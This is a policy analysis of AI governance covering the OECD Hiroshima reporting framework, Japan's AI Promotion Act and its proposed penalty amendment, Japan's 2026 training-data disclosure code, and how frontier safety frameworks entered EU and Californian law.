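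Companies can also learn from each other's reports. In its statement in the University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), NTT calls managing AI risks "not a competitive area but a collaborative one". A small developer can learn how Microsoft or NEC organises its reviews by reading their reports, without paying a consultant. Business customers can use the reports when they choose a supplier, and some companies wrote theirs mainly for that purpose.

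The questionnaire could also be a basis for later rules. Some interviewees hoped that one report would eventually satisfy several national laws, and Japanese officials already advise companies to use the framework. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but it would also give official weight to answers that nobody has checked, on a form that some of the same companies helped to design. Judges and officials might then accept a completed report as proof of good governance, as American judges did with employers' grievance procedures. The OECD warns against this in its disclaimer, which states that participation does not amount to compliance with other frameworks.

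Some companies aimed their reports at ministries and regulators. According to Ema and colleagues, these companies wanted to appear responsible and ready for oversight, and to influence the rules. They were open about this motive, and it does not make their answers false, but it means officials can't treat these reports as neutral evidence of what the industry can do.

### Ranking, auditing and silence

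In June 2025 Ema and colleagues showed company staff and officials a set of criteria for judging the reports, with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers then advised against simple scores, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it. A company might write longer answers to gain points without making its products safer. The OECD's summary adds that ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admits a weakness might score worse than one that hides it.

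This objection has some merit, but the companies that made it also benefit from the lack of scores. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with better practices than its rivals gains little if outsiders cannot see the difference, and that companies may resist comparisons that would expose gaps. Independent checks would address honesty more directly than a ban on rankings. Ema and colleagues would leave audits to other schemes, while Bogen and colleagues want the reports to show who audited what, when, and with what result.

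Bogen and colleagues' assessment also calls for some caution because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give money to Brookings. One of the authors had also moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the assessment appeared. The authors say that donations did not influence their findings. They reached survey respondents through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so the survey is weak evidence of how well the public knows the framework. Even in that group, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

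A company that does not report faces no penalty and need not give a reason, whereas a comply-or-explain rule would require it to give one publicly. Much of the G7 code derives from the White House commitments, which sixteen companies signed. By the end of November 2026, only seven of them had filed a report. The nine that had not were Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. Inflection AI had publicly welcomed the code in 2023.

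## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the proposal to add penalties

Japan passed its first law specifically about AI, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, a month after the first organisations reported under the OECD framework. The Act commits the government to promoting AI and requires companies to cooperate, but companies that refuse face no penalty. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would let the government issue orders and punish companies that disobey them. The government has not yet finished the bill or submitted it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

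### Early supporters of binding rules

Some advisers to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party already wanted penalties before the Act existed. In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the party's AI project team wrote *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikugai and colleagues, 2024). They noted that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for frontier models, and proposed a law for developers of such models in Japan. Most of the duties in the proposal matched commitments that a few American companies had made to the White House in 2023, and the law would have made these binding in Japan. They included internal and external testing, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights.

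The draft was a form of co-regulation, with companies helping to work out the details. In April, the software lobby group BSA (2024) supported the draft's aims and welcomed the explicit role for the private sector. Its support was general, so it could still have opposed particular duties later.

The party itself chose a lighter approach in its *AI White Paper 2024*, published on the same day as BSA's reply. It aimed to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world and favoured voluntary action, supported by soft law and the minimum necessary binding law. The idea of special rules for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI survived, because a government paper the following month, *Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), still treated them as a separate category.

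### Who advised the government

In July 2024 the government added a study group on legislation to the AI Strategy Council, which had advised it since May 2023. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. After the Act passed, he also chaired a new expert panel, whose working group prepared the 2026 amendment. The table shows the business and consumer members of each body, based on attendance lists in official minutes from September 2024, December 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, and a list of the working group's members on the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

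| Body | People from companies and business groups | People from consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council | Sony Research, the cloud company Sakura Internet, the creative agency Cork | None |
| Study group on legislation | Fujitsu, NTT, Keidanren (an NEC employee), a software association, the Japan Deep Learning Association | An association of consumer counsellors |
| Expert panel, first meeting | Sony, NEC, ABEJA, Sakana AI, Sakura Internet, Cork, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY | None |
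| Working group on the amendment | ABEJA, Keidanren | None |

Business people held seven of the 16 places at the expert panel's first meeting and two of the seven places in the working group. Consumer counsellors had a place on the study group but no equivalent on the later bodies, which falls short of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism.

Miho Naganuma of NEC, who leads a Keidanren working group on international strategy, represented the federation on the study group, the expert panel and the amendment working group. In the 2024 consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business, Keidanren asked for wording that left companies more discretion.

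Supporters of binding rules also stayed involved. Jun Okada, a lawyer who co-wrote the February 2024 draft, sat on the AI Strategy Council. His co-authors Naoto Ikugai, a law professor, and Keiji Tonomura, another lawyer, sat on the study group. All three are now among the seven members of the working group on the amendment. The government therefore had advisers who wanted penalties when it decided in 2025 not to include any.

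The study group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to the official summary of its interim report. A Google policy official for the Asia-Pacific region was among those who spoke in September 2024.

The public had four weeks, from 27 December 2024, to comment on the group's draft report. The consultation results (2025) show 4,217 comments from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The organisations included JEITA, the AI Governance Association, newspaper publishers, record companies, film workers and consumer counsellors. About a quarter of the organisations were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

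Heads of AI companies also had direct access to Japanese leaders. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in April 2023, a month before the AI Strategy Council first met. On 3 February 2025, Altman and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, one day before the council and the study group completed the interim report. The timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the report, because the government had published the draft in December. The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told a party hearing that the changes so far are only the beginning, but he was talking about the speed of AI progress, not regulation.

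### Why the Act has no penalties

In its summary of the Act (2025), the Cabinet Office said Japan was legislating because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about the technology. Existing criminal and industry-specific laws already covered many harms, so the new law would fill gaps and coordinate policy.

Jiji Press (2024) reported that the panel, in its interim report, wanted legal restrictions only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, and warned that excessive regulation could impede innovation. But the panel did want a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information after a serious problem. Ishiba told ministers to submit a bill early.

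Public anxiety could have supported stricter rules as easily as lighter ones. The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business group, supported the draft's emphasis on innovation but also said that improving safety was urgent, because many Japanese companies hesitated to use AI of unreliable quality. The advisers who opposed penalties were counting on companies to cooperate without them.

### What the Act requires of companies

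The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of all the ministers and chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Three articles matter most for company governance. Japanese Law Translation (2025), a government website, publishes them in English.

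Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products that use AI, or who uses AI in business, from OpenAI to a shop with an AI stock system. These companies should try to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens only have to try to cooperate. The Act has no sanction for companies that fail to cooperate.

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". Officials had the Hiroshima Process in mind, since the interim report's summary calls for guidelines that conform to it.

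Article 16 lets the government collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper AI development or use has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on the results. The government can also take "other necessary measures", but the Act does not say these may include orders or fines.

Article 16 resembles administrative guidance, which worked partly because companies depended on the ministry that issued it for other things. A foreign AI developer that sells subscriptions over the internet needs much less from the Cabinet Office.

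A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social change, and to act on the results if necessary. This provision later became the basis for the amendment.

### The guideline of December 2025

The Strategic Headquarters adopted its Article 13 guideline on 19 December 2025. The Headquarters declines to give "a single definition or standard of appropriateness" in the provisional English version, *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), because risks and public attitudes change. It says each organisation should decide what is suitable for its own AI and its own role in society.

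The guideline lists ten elements to consider. They are nearly the same as the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business, with AI literacy in place of education. It then asks companies, including foreign ones, to do five things in particular:

- Run a system of AI governance that covers the whole life of a product and involves senior management.
- Explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users how to use the AI properly.
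- Assess the risk of crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, and work to reduce false, biased or harmful output.
- Prepare a plan for keeping services running, or restoring them quickly, after a failure.
- Stay in contact with people whose data they use, including the owners of creative works.

The headquarters refers companies to other documents for the details, mostly in footnotes. It cites the G7 code of conduct and the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors as examples of international norms, and ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The headquarters also recommends the OECD reporting framework. In its view, a company that joins the framework, manages its AI to an international standard and publicises both can expect a higher corporate value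 and a competitive advantage.

A guideline issued under a Japanese statute now refers companies to a G7 text that draws heavily on American developers' procedures, which gives those procedures a new but weak legal status. A judge in a negligence case could cite the guideline as evidence of what the government expected, and a developer could cite its OECD report in reply. That would be legal endogeneity, although no court appears to have relied on the guideline in this way.

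The guideline goes beyond the White House list on some subjects. It encourages independent external testing alongside internal tests. If someone asks a company to disclose training data it regards as a trade secret, the company should first consider and discuss the request sincerely. Companies whose AI has a large effect on society should also look for ways to return benefits to the owners of creative works. The government later addressed training data again in a separate 2026 code.

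The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in June 2026 that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on revising the Basic Plan. It said it had objected to a similar process for the Article 13 guideline, and suggested a comment period of about a month. Short consultations probably matter more to outsiders and smaller firms than to companies such as NEC and ABEJA, whose staff already sit on the expert panel.

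### The Basic Plan

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, which combines policies to promote AI with measures against its risks, in December 2025. On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to expand the plan by summer 2026, with investment targets, reforms to rules and institutions, training and a data strategy. According to an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper, working groups were then meeting on these subjects and on strengthening the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that evaluates the safety of AI models.

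The plan treated cooperation as the main response to new risks. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (Japan Herald, 2026), which relays a Jiji report, describes the June 2026 draft revision. The government wanted to work with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter misuse of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, particularly for cyberattacks. The draft also supported technology for detecting AI-generated content. The government completed the revision in July, and by late October it was reconsidering the Act itself.

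### Companies that did not cooperate

The Article 16 powers had not worked as well as the government had hoped. In their draft outline of 18 November 2026, officials acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under the article. *Penalties limited to firms that ignore requests or orders*, in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported this and noted that the outline did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

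In early 2026, the press reported that the government had made enquiries to X, Elon Musk's social media company, about its chatbot Grok. The officials did not connect the complaint in their outline to that case, and it is unclear whether X was among the companies that refused.

Members of the working group identified other weaknesses at their first meeting, on 28 October. Some thought the voluntary arrangement worked in places and failed in others, and one suggested that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes somebody's rights have already been infringed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Members also observed that industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI, which leaves its development and testing without specific rules.

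In its interim report, the panel had wanted regulation only where voluntary action could not be expected. The government now had examples of companies declining to cooperate, which by that test strengthened the case for binding law, at least on information.

Other countries' laws and the growing capabilities of AI models were also factors in the proposal. The outline cites rising concern in 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected model behaviour, as well as the duties that EU and Californian law place on developers. On 9 November Takaichi told a meeting in France that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and related rules. Ziegler (2026), on the German-language site Sumikai, reported that she called there for closer international cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document.

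### From the first draft to the November outline

In their draft of 11 November, the officials initially said binding law was needed only for "specific" risks from AI models above some level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines, including the AI Guidelines for Business, would cover everything else.

| Subject | Draft of 11 November | Draft outline of 18 November | Jiji's account of the 27 November outline |
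|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Companies with high-performance AI must take measures against specific risks | Providers must take measures to keep people safe from AI risks | Providers of advanced AI services must act to prevent cyberattacks |
| Reports | Companies report to the government | Companies report serious harm and answer official requests for information | Companies report serious incidents |
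| Government powers | Recommendations, then orders if necessary | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | For disobeying orders | For disobeying orders or breaking the duty to report | For disobeying orders |
| AISI | Under discussion | A larger role | Not mentioned |

Jiji's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, published by Nippon.com (2026) and in a longer version by Tuoi Tre News (2026), does not make clear whether the panel dropped weapons and unexpected behaviour from the safety duty or Jiji left them out of its report. Jiji thought the panel had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

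The 18 November text is more detailed about who would have to comply. The law would cover providers, including foreign companies, if their AI could play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The officials might exclude AI built for a narrow, low-risk purpose. They were reluctant to put the same duties on a company that only builds another developer's model into its own product, provided the developer already has to ensure safety.

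Suppose criminals use a foreign developer's chatbot to break into a Japanese hospital's computers, and patients suffer because the hospital has to cancel operations. Under the draft, the sequence might be:

1. The developer reports the incident to the government.
2. Officials ask for information, such as which safeguards were in place and how the criminals evaded them. The developer could face a penalty for refusing.
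3. If the safeguards look inadequate, the government recommends changes, for example stricter checks on users who ask for help with hacking.
4. If the developer does not make them, the government orders it to.
5. If the developer disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

Under the existing Act, the government could ask for the information and give advice, but could do nothing further if the developer ignored it. Even under the draft, the developer would not be penalized simply for having poor safeguards. The officials call the draft's penalty "indirect" and rejected direct punishment for acts or omissions in developing or using AI. At least one working group member had asked them to consider both direct penalties and emergency orders.

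The 18 November outline contains no fine amounts or technical threshold. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on the Pakistani site Paktechstan, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year for individuals, and on-site inspections. These figures need confirmation from the bill or an official document. If they are correct, the maximum fine would be lower than the $1 million that the working group's papers give for American state laws, and far lower than the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The largest developers could easily afford the Japanese fine, so an order or bad publicity might worry them more.

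The threshold will determine how many companies the law affects. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and California sets its at 10²⁶. A member of the Japanese group expected models to need less computation over time to reach a given ability, and also wanted tests of what models can do.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions (SoftBank's AI developer), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The meeting was closed, and the Cabinet Office withheld the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. The papers it released show the positions of three of the companies.

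Anthropic supported binding rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models because it considered voluntary efforts insufficient. It proposed mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report, and asked the government to count reports under the Hiroshima Process towards the new legal duty.

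Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. If Japan introduced incident reporting, Google wanted it limited to cases such as those that caused serious damage in Japan, and aligned with existing cyberattack reporting rules. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company regardless of size, nationality or whether it publishes its model weights.

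SB Intuitions asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The company feared that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the rules did not reach services run from abroad.

A week later, officials included several of these points in their outline. They promised to consider consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and less duplication between reporting procedures, and the outline covered foreign companies. The duty to report serious harm resembles what Google wanted, although officials could also ask for information when harm was only likely. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports are not among the outline's five legal provisions.

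The hearing cannot explain all of this. Members had raised the problem of foreign companies on 28 October, two weeks before SB Intuitions did, and the draft presented on 11 November already limited penalties to disobeying orders. The companies are more likely to have influenced the promises on trade secrets and duplicate procedures, but reporting laws ordinarily include such precautions, and the public loses little from them as long as the government can still obtain the information.

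### Capture and co-regulation

The 2025 Act looks at first like a possible case of capture. Advisers had proposed binding duties for frontier developers, but the party chose a lighter law, and companies and business groups sat on the bodies that advised on it. If the February 2024 draft represents the public interest, then policy moved away from the public interest, which is Carpenter and Moss's second condition for capture.

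The evidence for the third condition is much weaker here. BSA praised the stricter proposal, and the people who wrote it advised the government throughout. The ruling party also had its own reason to prefer a light law, since it wanted Japan to catch up in AI. Capture is therefore not needed to explain the government's choice. Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from a statute's stated aims, but this does not support a claim of capture either, because the Act's main stated aim is to promote AI.

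Corrosive capture also fits poorly with the amendment, since companies that had captured the government would presumably have prevented it. Under Stigler's theory, large companies may instead welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's proposals could favor it in this way if it already produces similar reports for other governments. But the officials' criteria, high performance and substantial use in Japan, would exempt most small developers, and they do not include Google's request to apply safety standards to companies of every size.

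The amendment fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid better. The government began with guidance, found that some companies did not respond, and is now preparing recommendations, orders and penalties for the small group whose models it considers most dangerous. Everyone else would stay at the base of the pyramid, under voluntary guidance. One weakness is that the meetings are closed and the minutes of the first leave out the speakers' names, so the public cannot tell whether the members from ABEJA and Keidanren argued for lighter duties.

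The narrow scope also leaves out many people. A law on cyberattacks would not help a job applicant whom a company rejects because of a biased screening tool. On 24 November a separate government panel began to look at one related gap, the question of who should pay when an AI agent makes a mistake such as an unwanted purchase. Joji Shishido chairs both this panel and the working group on the amendment. According to Jiji's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), the panel is expected to report in June 2027 at the earliest.

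According to Jiji, the government wants to finish the amendment bill early. Faisal reported that it planned to submit the bill in the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in January. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a Kyodo report, wrote that the government would publish its full reform plan by the end of 2026.

The effect of a binding duty will depend heavily on how officials decide whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Faisal reported that AISI would carry out technical assessments. If its staff test the models, the government will have its own evidence. If they mainly read the companies' frameworks and reports, as Anthropic's proposal on Hiroshima reporting would encourage, a developer could meet the duty largely with documents it already publishes voluntarily.

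## Japan's 2026 code on AI training data

On 25 August 2026 the Japanese government published a voluntary code on intellectual property for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It mainly covers training data, meaning the text, pictures, music and other material that AI models learn from. Record companies had asked for fuller training records in the 2024 consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business, with little success. By 2026 AI companies faced organised pressure for disclosure from newspapers, publishers, broadcasters, record companies and the anime industry.

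Japanese law gives developers a strong position in this dispute. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets them copy works for data analysis without permission, provided the purpose is not to let anyone enjoy the works. Someone who sues over an AI-generated picture has to show both that it resembles an existing work and that it derives from that work. Derivation is hard to prove while developers keep their training data secret. Rights holders therefore want developers to disclose that data so they can use it as evidence. They also hope disclosure will lead developers to negotiate licences.

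### Who wrote it

The Cabinet Office's provisional English version is titled *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*. According to a National Diet Library notice, the code was issued by the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister heads.

Officials wrote the drafts, and a panel of 13 discussed them. The chair, Toshiya Watanabe, had also chaired METI's committees on company guidelines. The members included several law professors; Jun Okada, one of the lawyers who proposed binding rules for frontier developers in 2024; Yosuke Okada, the founder of ABEJA; and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, an agency that represents manga artists and novelists.

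Officials discussed a voluntary guideline with the panel before presenting a first draft on 12 December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 10th meeting (2025). That draft covered AI in general, but the version released for public comment two weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, covered only generative AI. By 26 January the government had received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. The panel held hearings on 21 and 23 April and approved a revised text on 18 August.

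### What companies should do

The code has three principles:

1. A company publishes an outline of its models, its training data and its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. It also reports what it does to protect intellectual property, such as respecting paywalls, avoiding pirate sites and keeping training logs for a time.
2. People who are taking or preparing legal action to protect their works can ask whether the training data include a particular web address.
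3. People who have made something with the company's AI, and then found similar content online, can ask the same question.

Under the second and third principles, requesters must give their reasons and promise to use the answer only for the purpose they state. AI users must also provide their prompt and the result, and promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings. The company may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, but not to the point that people give up on asking. It only has to check information it can easily access.

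Suppose an illustrator is preparing a lawsuit because an AI-generated picture closely resembles one she posted on a large art-sharing site. She sends the developer the address of her page. Under the code, the developer should tell her whether it collected data from that site, but a footnote makes clear that she cannot expect to learn whether it collected her picture. A yes would be very useful to a newspaper that owns its whole website, but it would tell the illustrator only that her picture was one of perhaps millions that the developer might have copied.

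The code covers foreign companies that offer services to Japan. A company that adapts another developer's model for a particular industry is responsible only for what it added.

### Accepting, explaining or ignoring

The code takes a "comply or explain" approach. A company that accepts it says so on its website, describes how it carries out each principle, gives reasons for any it does not, and notifies the Cabinet Office. The company should generally update this information every year. The Cabinet Office publishes a list of these companies with links to their statements, but it does not review the statements or answer outsiders' questions about them.

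Some standards apply to explanations. A company that has no system for answering requests should say when it will have one, and it cannot simply point to a restriction in its own terms of service. It may say that disclosure is technically impossible if it gives grounds. In officials' sample answers, a company declines to name the supplier of its model because their contract is confidential. When a panel member asked whether a small firm could cite lack of money, officials replied that cost alone would hardly be enough. But the Cabinet Office will not check, so a company that gives cost as its only reason can still appear on the list.

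Companies that ignore the code do not have to explain why. Britain's listing rules, by contrast, require every company they cover to comply with the country's code for listed companies or explain why it has not. The Japanese scheme depends on customers and business partners noticing which companies are missing from the list. In a seminar for companies, Masayuki Watanabe, of the law firm Miyake, warned them against ignoring the code because the list would make their responses visible.

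### What rights holders wanted

The newspapers' association told the panel that some crawlers ignored its members' instructions to stay out or concealed their identity, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 11th meeting (2026). The *Yomiuri*, *Asahi* and *Nikkei* newspapers had sued the AI search company Perplexity, and the association said gathering evidence took excessive work. It wanted developers to disclose whether they had used a particular article, and it wanted the code to cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system looks up articles while answering a question. It also wanted the government to consider legislation quickly if influential foreign companies did not improve.

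The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which had objected to OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 on behalf of anime and games companies, compared its dealings with American developers to a Little League team playing a Major League one. It too wanted answers about works, not only web addresses.

Two days later, book and magazine publishers called for paid licences and wanted developers to share responsibility when their AI infringes copyright (Cabinet Office, minutes of the 12th meeting, 2026). Record companies feared that firms would label anything inconvenient a trade secret. Their international federation wanted developers to disclose the source address and collection date of training material.

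Individual creators had no spokesperson at the hearings. According to one written comment, many had closed their social media accounts or deleted their work to keep it out of training data. Another called for the government to keep an AI service off the market until the company gave an adequate explanation.

### What AI companies wanted

BSA, the software lobby group, wanted to delete the second and third principles, narrow the scope and avoid any link to government purchasing. It had earlier objected in writing to the line telling developers not to infringe intellectual property when they use data, because that line might cast doubt on lawful training. JEITA, whose members include rights holders as well as AI companies, asked for lighter duties where the risk of infringement was low. The Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, but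 the final text still refers only to the spirit of the Act.

Eleven AI start-ups, including ABEJA, argued that the OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process was the real international scheme for disclosure and already covered copyright. The OECD framework would also have been easier for them, because rights holders cannot use its form to ask about a particular website. ABEJA made this argument at the hearing while its founder sat on the panel.

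BSA's main technical argument was that a model stores statistical patterns, not its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to one web address. Even if this is right, it is not enough to reject the second principle, which concerns what the developer collected. That information would be in the collection records. ABEJA's representative conceded that crawler logs could reveal it, but said that, as far as he knew, ordinary crawlers do not automatically record every page they download. A company without such records might honestly be unable to say what it had collected.

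The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies in many industries, made the stronger objection that a developer expecting a lawsuit is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself. Jun Okada had the same doubt. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 13th meeting (2026), officials replied that the principle could still help when the defendant was not an AI company, and that they would have to consider legislation if voluntary answers proved inadequate.

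### From draft to final code

| Subject | December 2025 consultation draft | August 2026 code | Moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Nearly all that offer generative AI to the public | Exempts many contractors, tools for a single company or group, and low-risk tools for one industry | AI companies |
| Legal status | No forced disclosure | Adds that the code is not legally binding | AI companies |
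| Sensitive information | Mentions trade secrets | Adds safety and security, and repeats the protection under each principle | AI companies |
| Training process | Methods and parameter settings | Methods | AI companies |
| Government incentives | Expected for companies, based on their disclosures | Removed | AI companies |
| Data used in RAG | Not mentioned | Included in the outline | Newspapers |
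| Open-source software | Companies could give licence details in place of some answers | Exception removed | Critics on both sides |
| Answers to rights holders and users | Included | Kept, but a company may explain that an answer is technically impossible | Partly each side |

The narrower scope is the largest change, though it does rights holders little harm in many cases. For example, a chatbot that a manufacturer trains only on its own manuals, for its own staff, does not threaten newspapers. Several panel members found the new exemptions confusing. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar, asked why a service that almost never produces infringing content should be exempt only if it serves a particular industry. Officials replied that a broader exemption might let companies evade the code.

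The removal of incentives received less attention, and the official who presented the revisions on 18 August did not mention it. The newspapers' association had wanted the government to make compliance a condition of subsidies. BSA and JEITA had warned that a link to government programmes would make the code compulsory in practice. Yosuke Okada still asked officials to make sure the code did not become a hurdle in public tenders or stock exchange listings.

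The final code also adds a sentence urging people not to criticise a company immediately just because it leaves some items undisclosed. Some commenters had worried about damage to companies' reputations. But the code has no penalties or reviews, so public criticism is one of the few things that might push a company to disclose more.

The new footnotes explicitly exclude answers about individual works, which rights holders had wanted. The December draft was somewhat ambiguous on this point. AI companies did not get everything they asked for either, as the code kept the line about not infringing intellectual property and the advice to use watermarks where possible.

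### First reactions

BSA commented on the revised text on 20 August, five days before publication, and welcomed officials' adoption of some of its proposals. It mentioned the non-binding status, the protection for sensitive information and the much narrower scope. Yosuke Okada told the panel that AI companies would find the new version easier to follow.

According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, companies can accept all or part of the code. The government planned to start receiving their notifications around autumn 2026. Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) described mixed reactions among the Japanese public a week after publication. Many people welcomed the effort to prevent infringement, but some doubted that companies, especially large foreign ones, would comply without penalties. The article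 did not name any company that had accepted the code.

Some panel members shared these doubts. Kensaku Fukui, a copyright lawyer, said in April that many Japanese AI companies seemed to assume in their comments that they would comply, while large foreign ones might accept the code and then offer explanations instead of complying. He thought a small change in the law could make the code far more effective. The newspapers, JEITA and some start-ups also feared that honest domestic companies would bear costs that foreign rivals avoided.

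### Two industries and the capture test

Organised opposition affected the content of the code more than its legal force. The duty to answer rights holders and users stayed in even though BSA, JEITA and the start-ups argued against it, and the newspapers got RAG included. No other official text in Japan's voluntary system lets outsiders question a developer in this way. But the government had settled on a voluntary approach before the rights holders' hearings, and the final code is weaker than the draft because it offers companies no incentives.

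Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the evidence that industry caused a shift is stronger here than for the G7 code. BSA's requests are on record, officials attributed the main revisions to the public comments, and BSA thanked the officials for the result. It is less clear that the shift harmed the public, because newspapers and record companies are also industries, with an interest in licence fees. A rule written entirely to their wishes might have left Japan with fewer or more expensive AI services.

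The code's stated aim of balancing AI progress with intellectual property protection is a fairer measure of the public interest than either side's demands. Exempting low-risk tools fits that aim. Dropping the incentives is harder to justify, although it removed the risk that small firms would feel forced to comply. If this is capture, it is weak capture, since rights holders can still expect more information under the code than without it.

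The creative industries could not fully fill the role that Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism gives to citizens' groups. Companies and their associations made all the presentations at the April hearings. No group representing people who use AI to make things spoke, although the third principle exists for them.

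## Frontier safety frameworks written into European and Californian law

A company that ignores Japan's training data code risks little more than being left off a government list. The European Union and California also began with documents that companies had written for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, but backed them with legal penalties. In these frameworks, developers of the most capable models state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

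### Inside a framework

Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems without human researchers. It rates a model "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if the model could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

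For cyberattacks, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Staff test how well the model finds and exploits security flaws, and write up the results.
2. If the model reaches "High", they describe the safeguards, such as monitoring users for signs of hacking and protecting the model weights from theft.
3. An internal advisory group reviews both documents and recommends a decision.
4. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release the model, and the board can reverse their decision.

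The rule that "Critical" models need safeguards during development applied in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. The pause suggests that a framework can affect what a company does, though OpenAI was still judging itself.

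### From company policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, with help from the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4 and later became METR. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

Days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, but none from Japan. Each company promised to publish a framework if it had not already done so, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

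Unlike the G7 code, the Seoul commitments therefore have a point at which a developer must stop, but each company decides where it lies.

Later frameworks had a similar structure. METR (2025) checked nine newer policies for components it had found in earlier ones, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, security for model weights, limits on how people can use a model, and conditions for halting a release. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento therefore had an existing format they could use.

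### A voluntary code with binding duties behind it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts.

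The code is a form of co-regulation. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties, while one that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. Refusing to sign therefore does not exempt a company from fines, though it may mean more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

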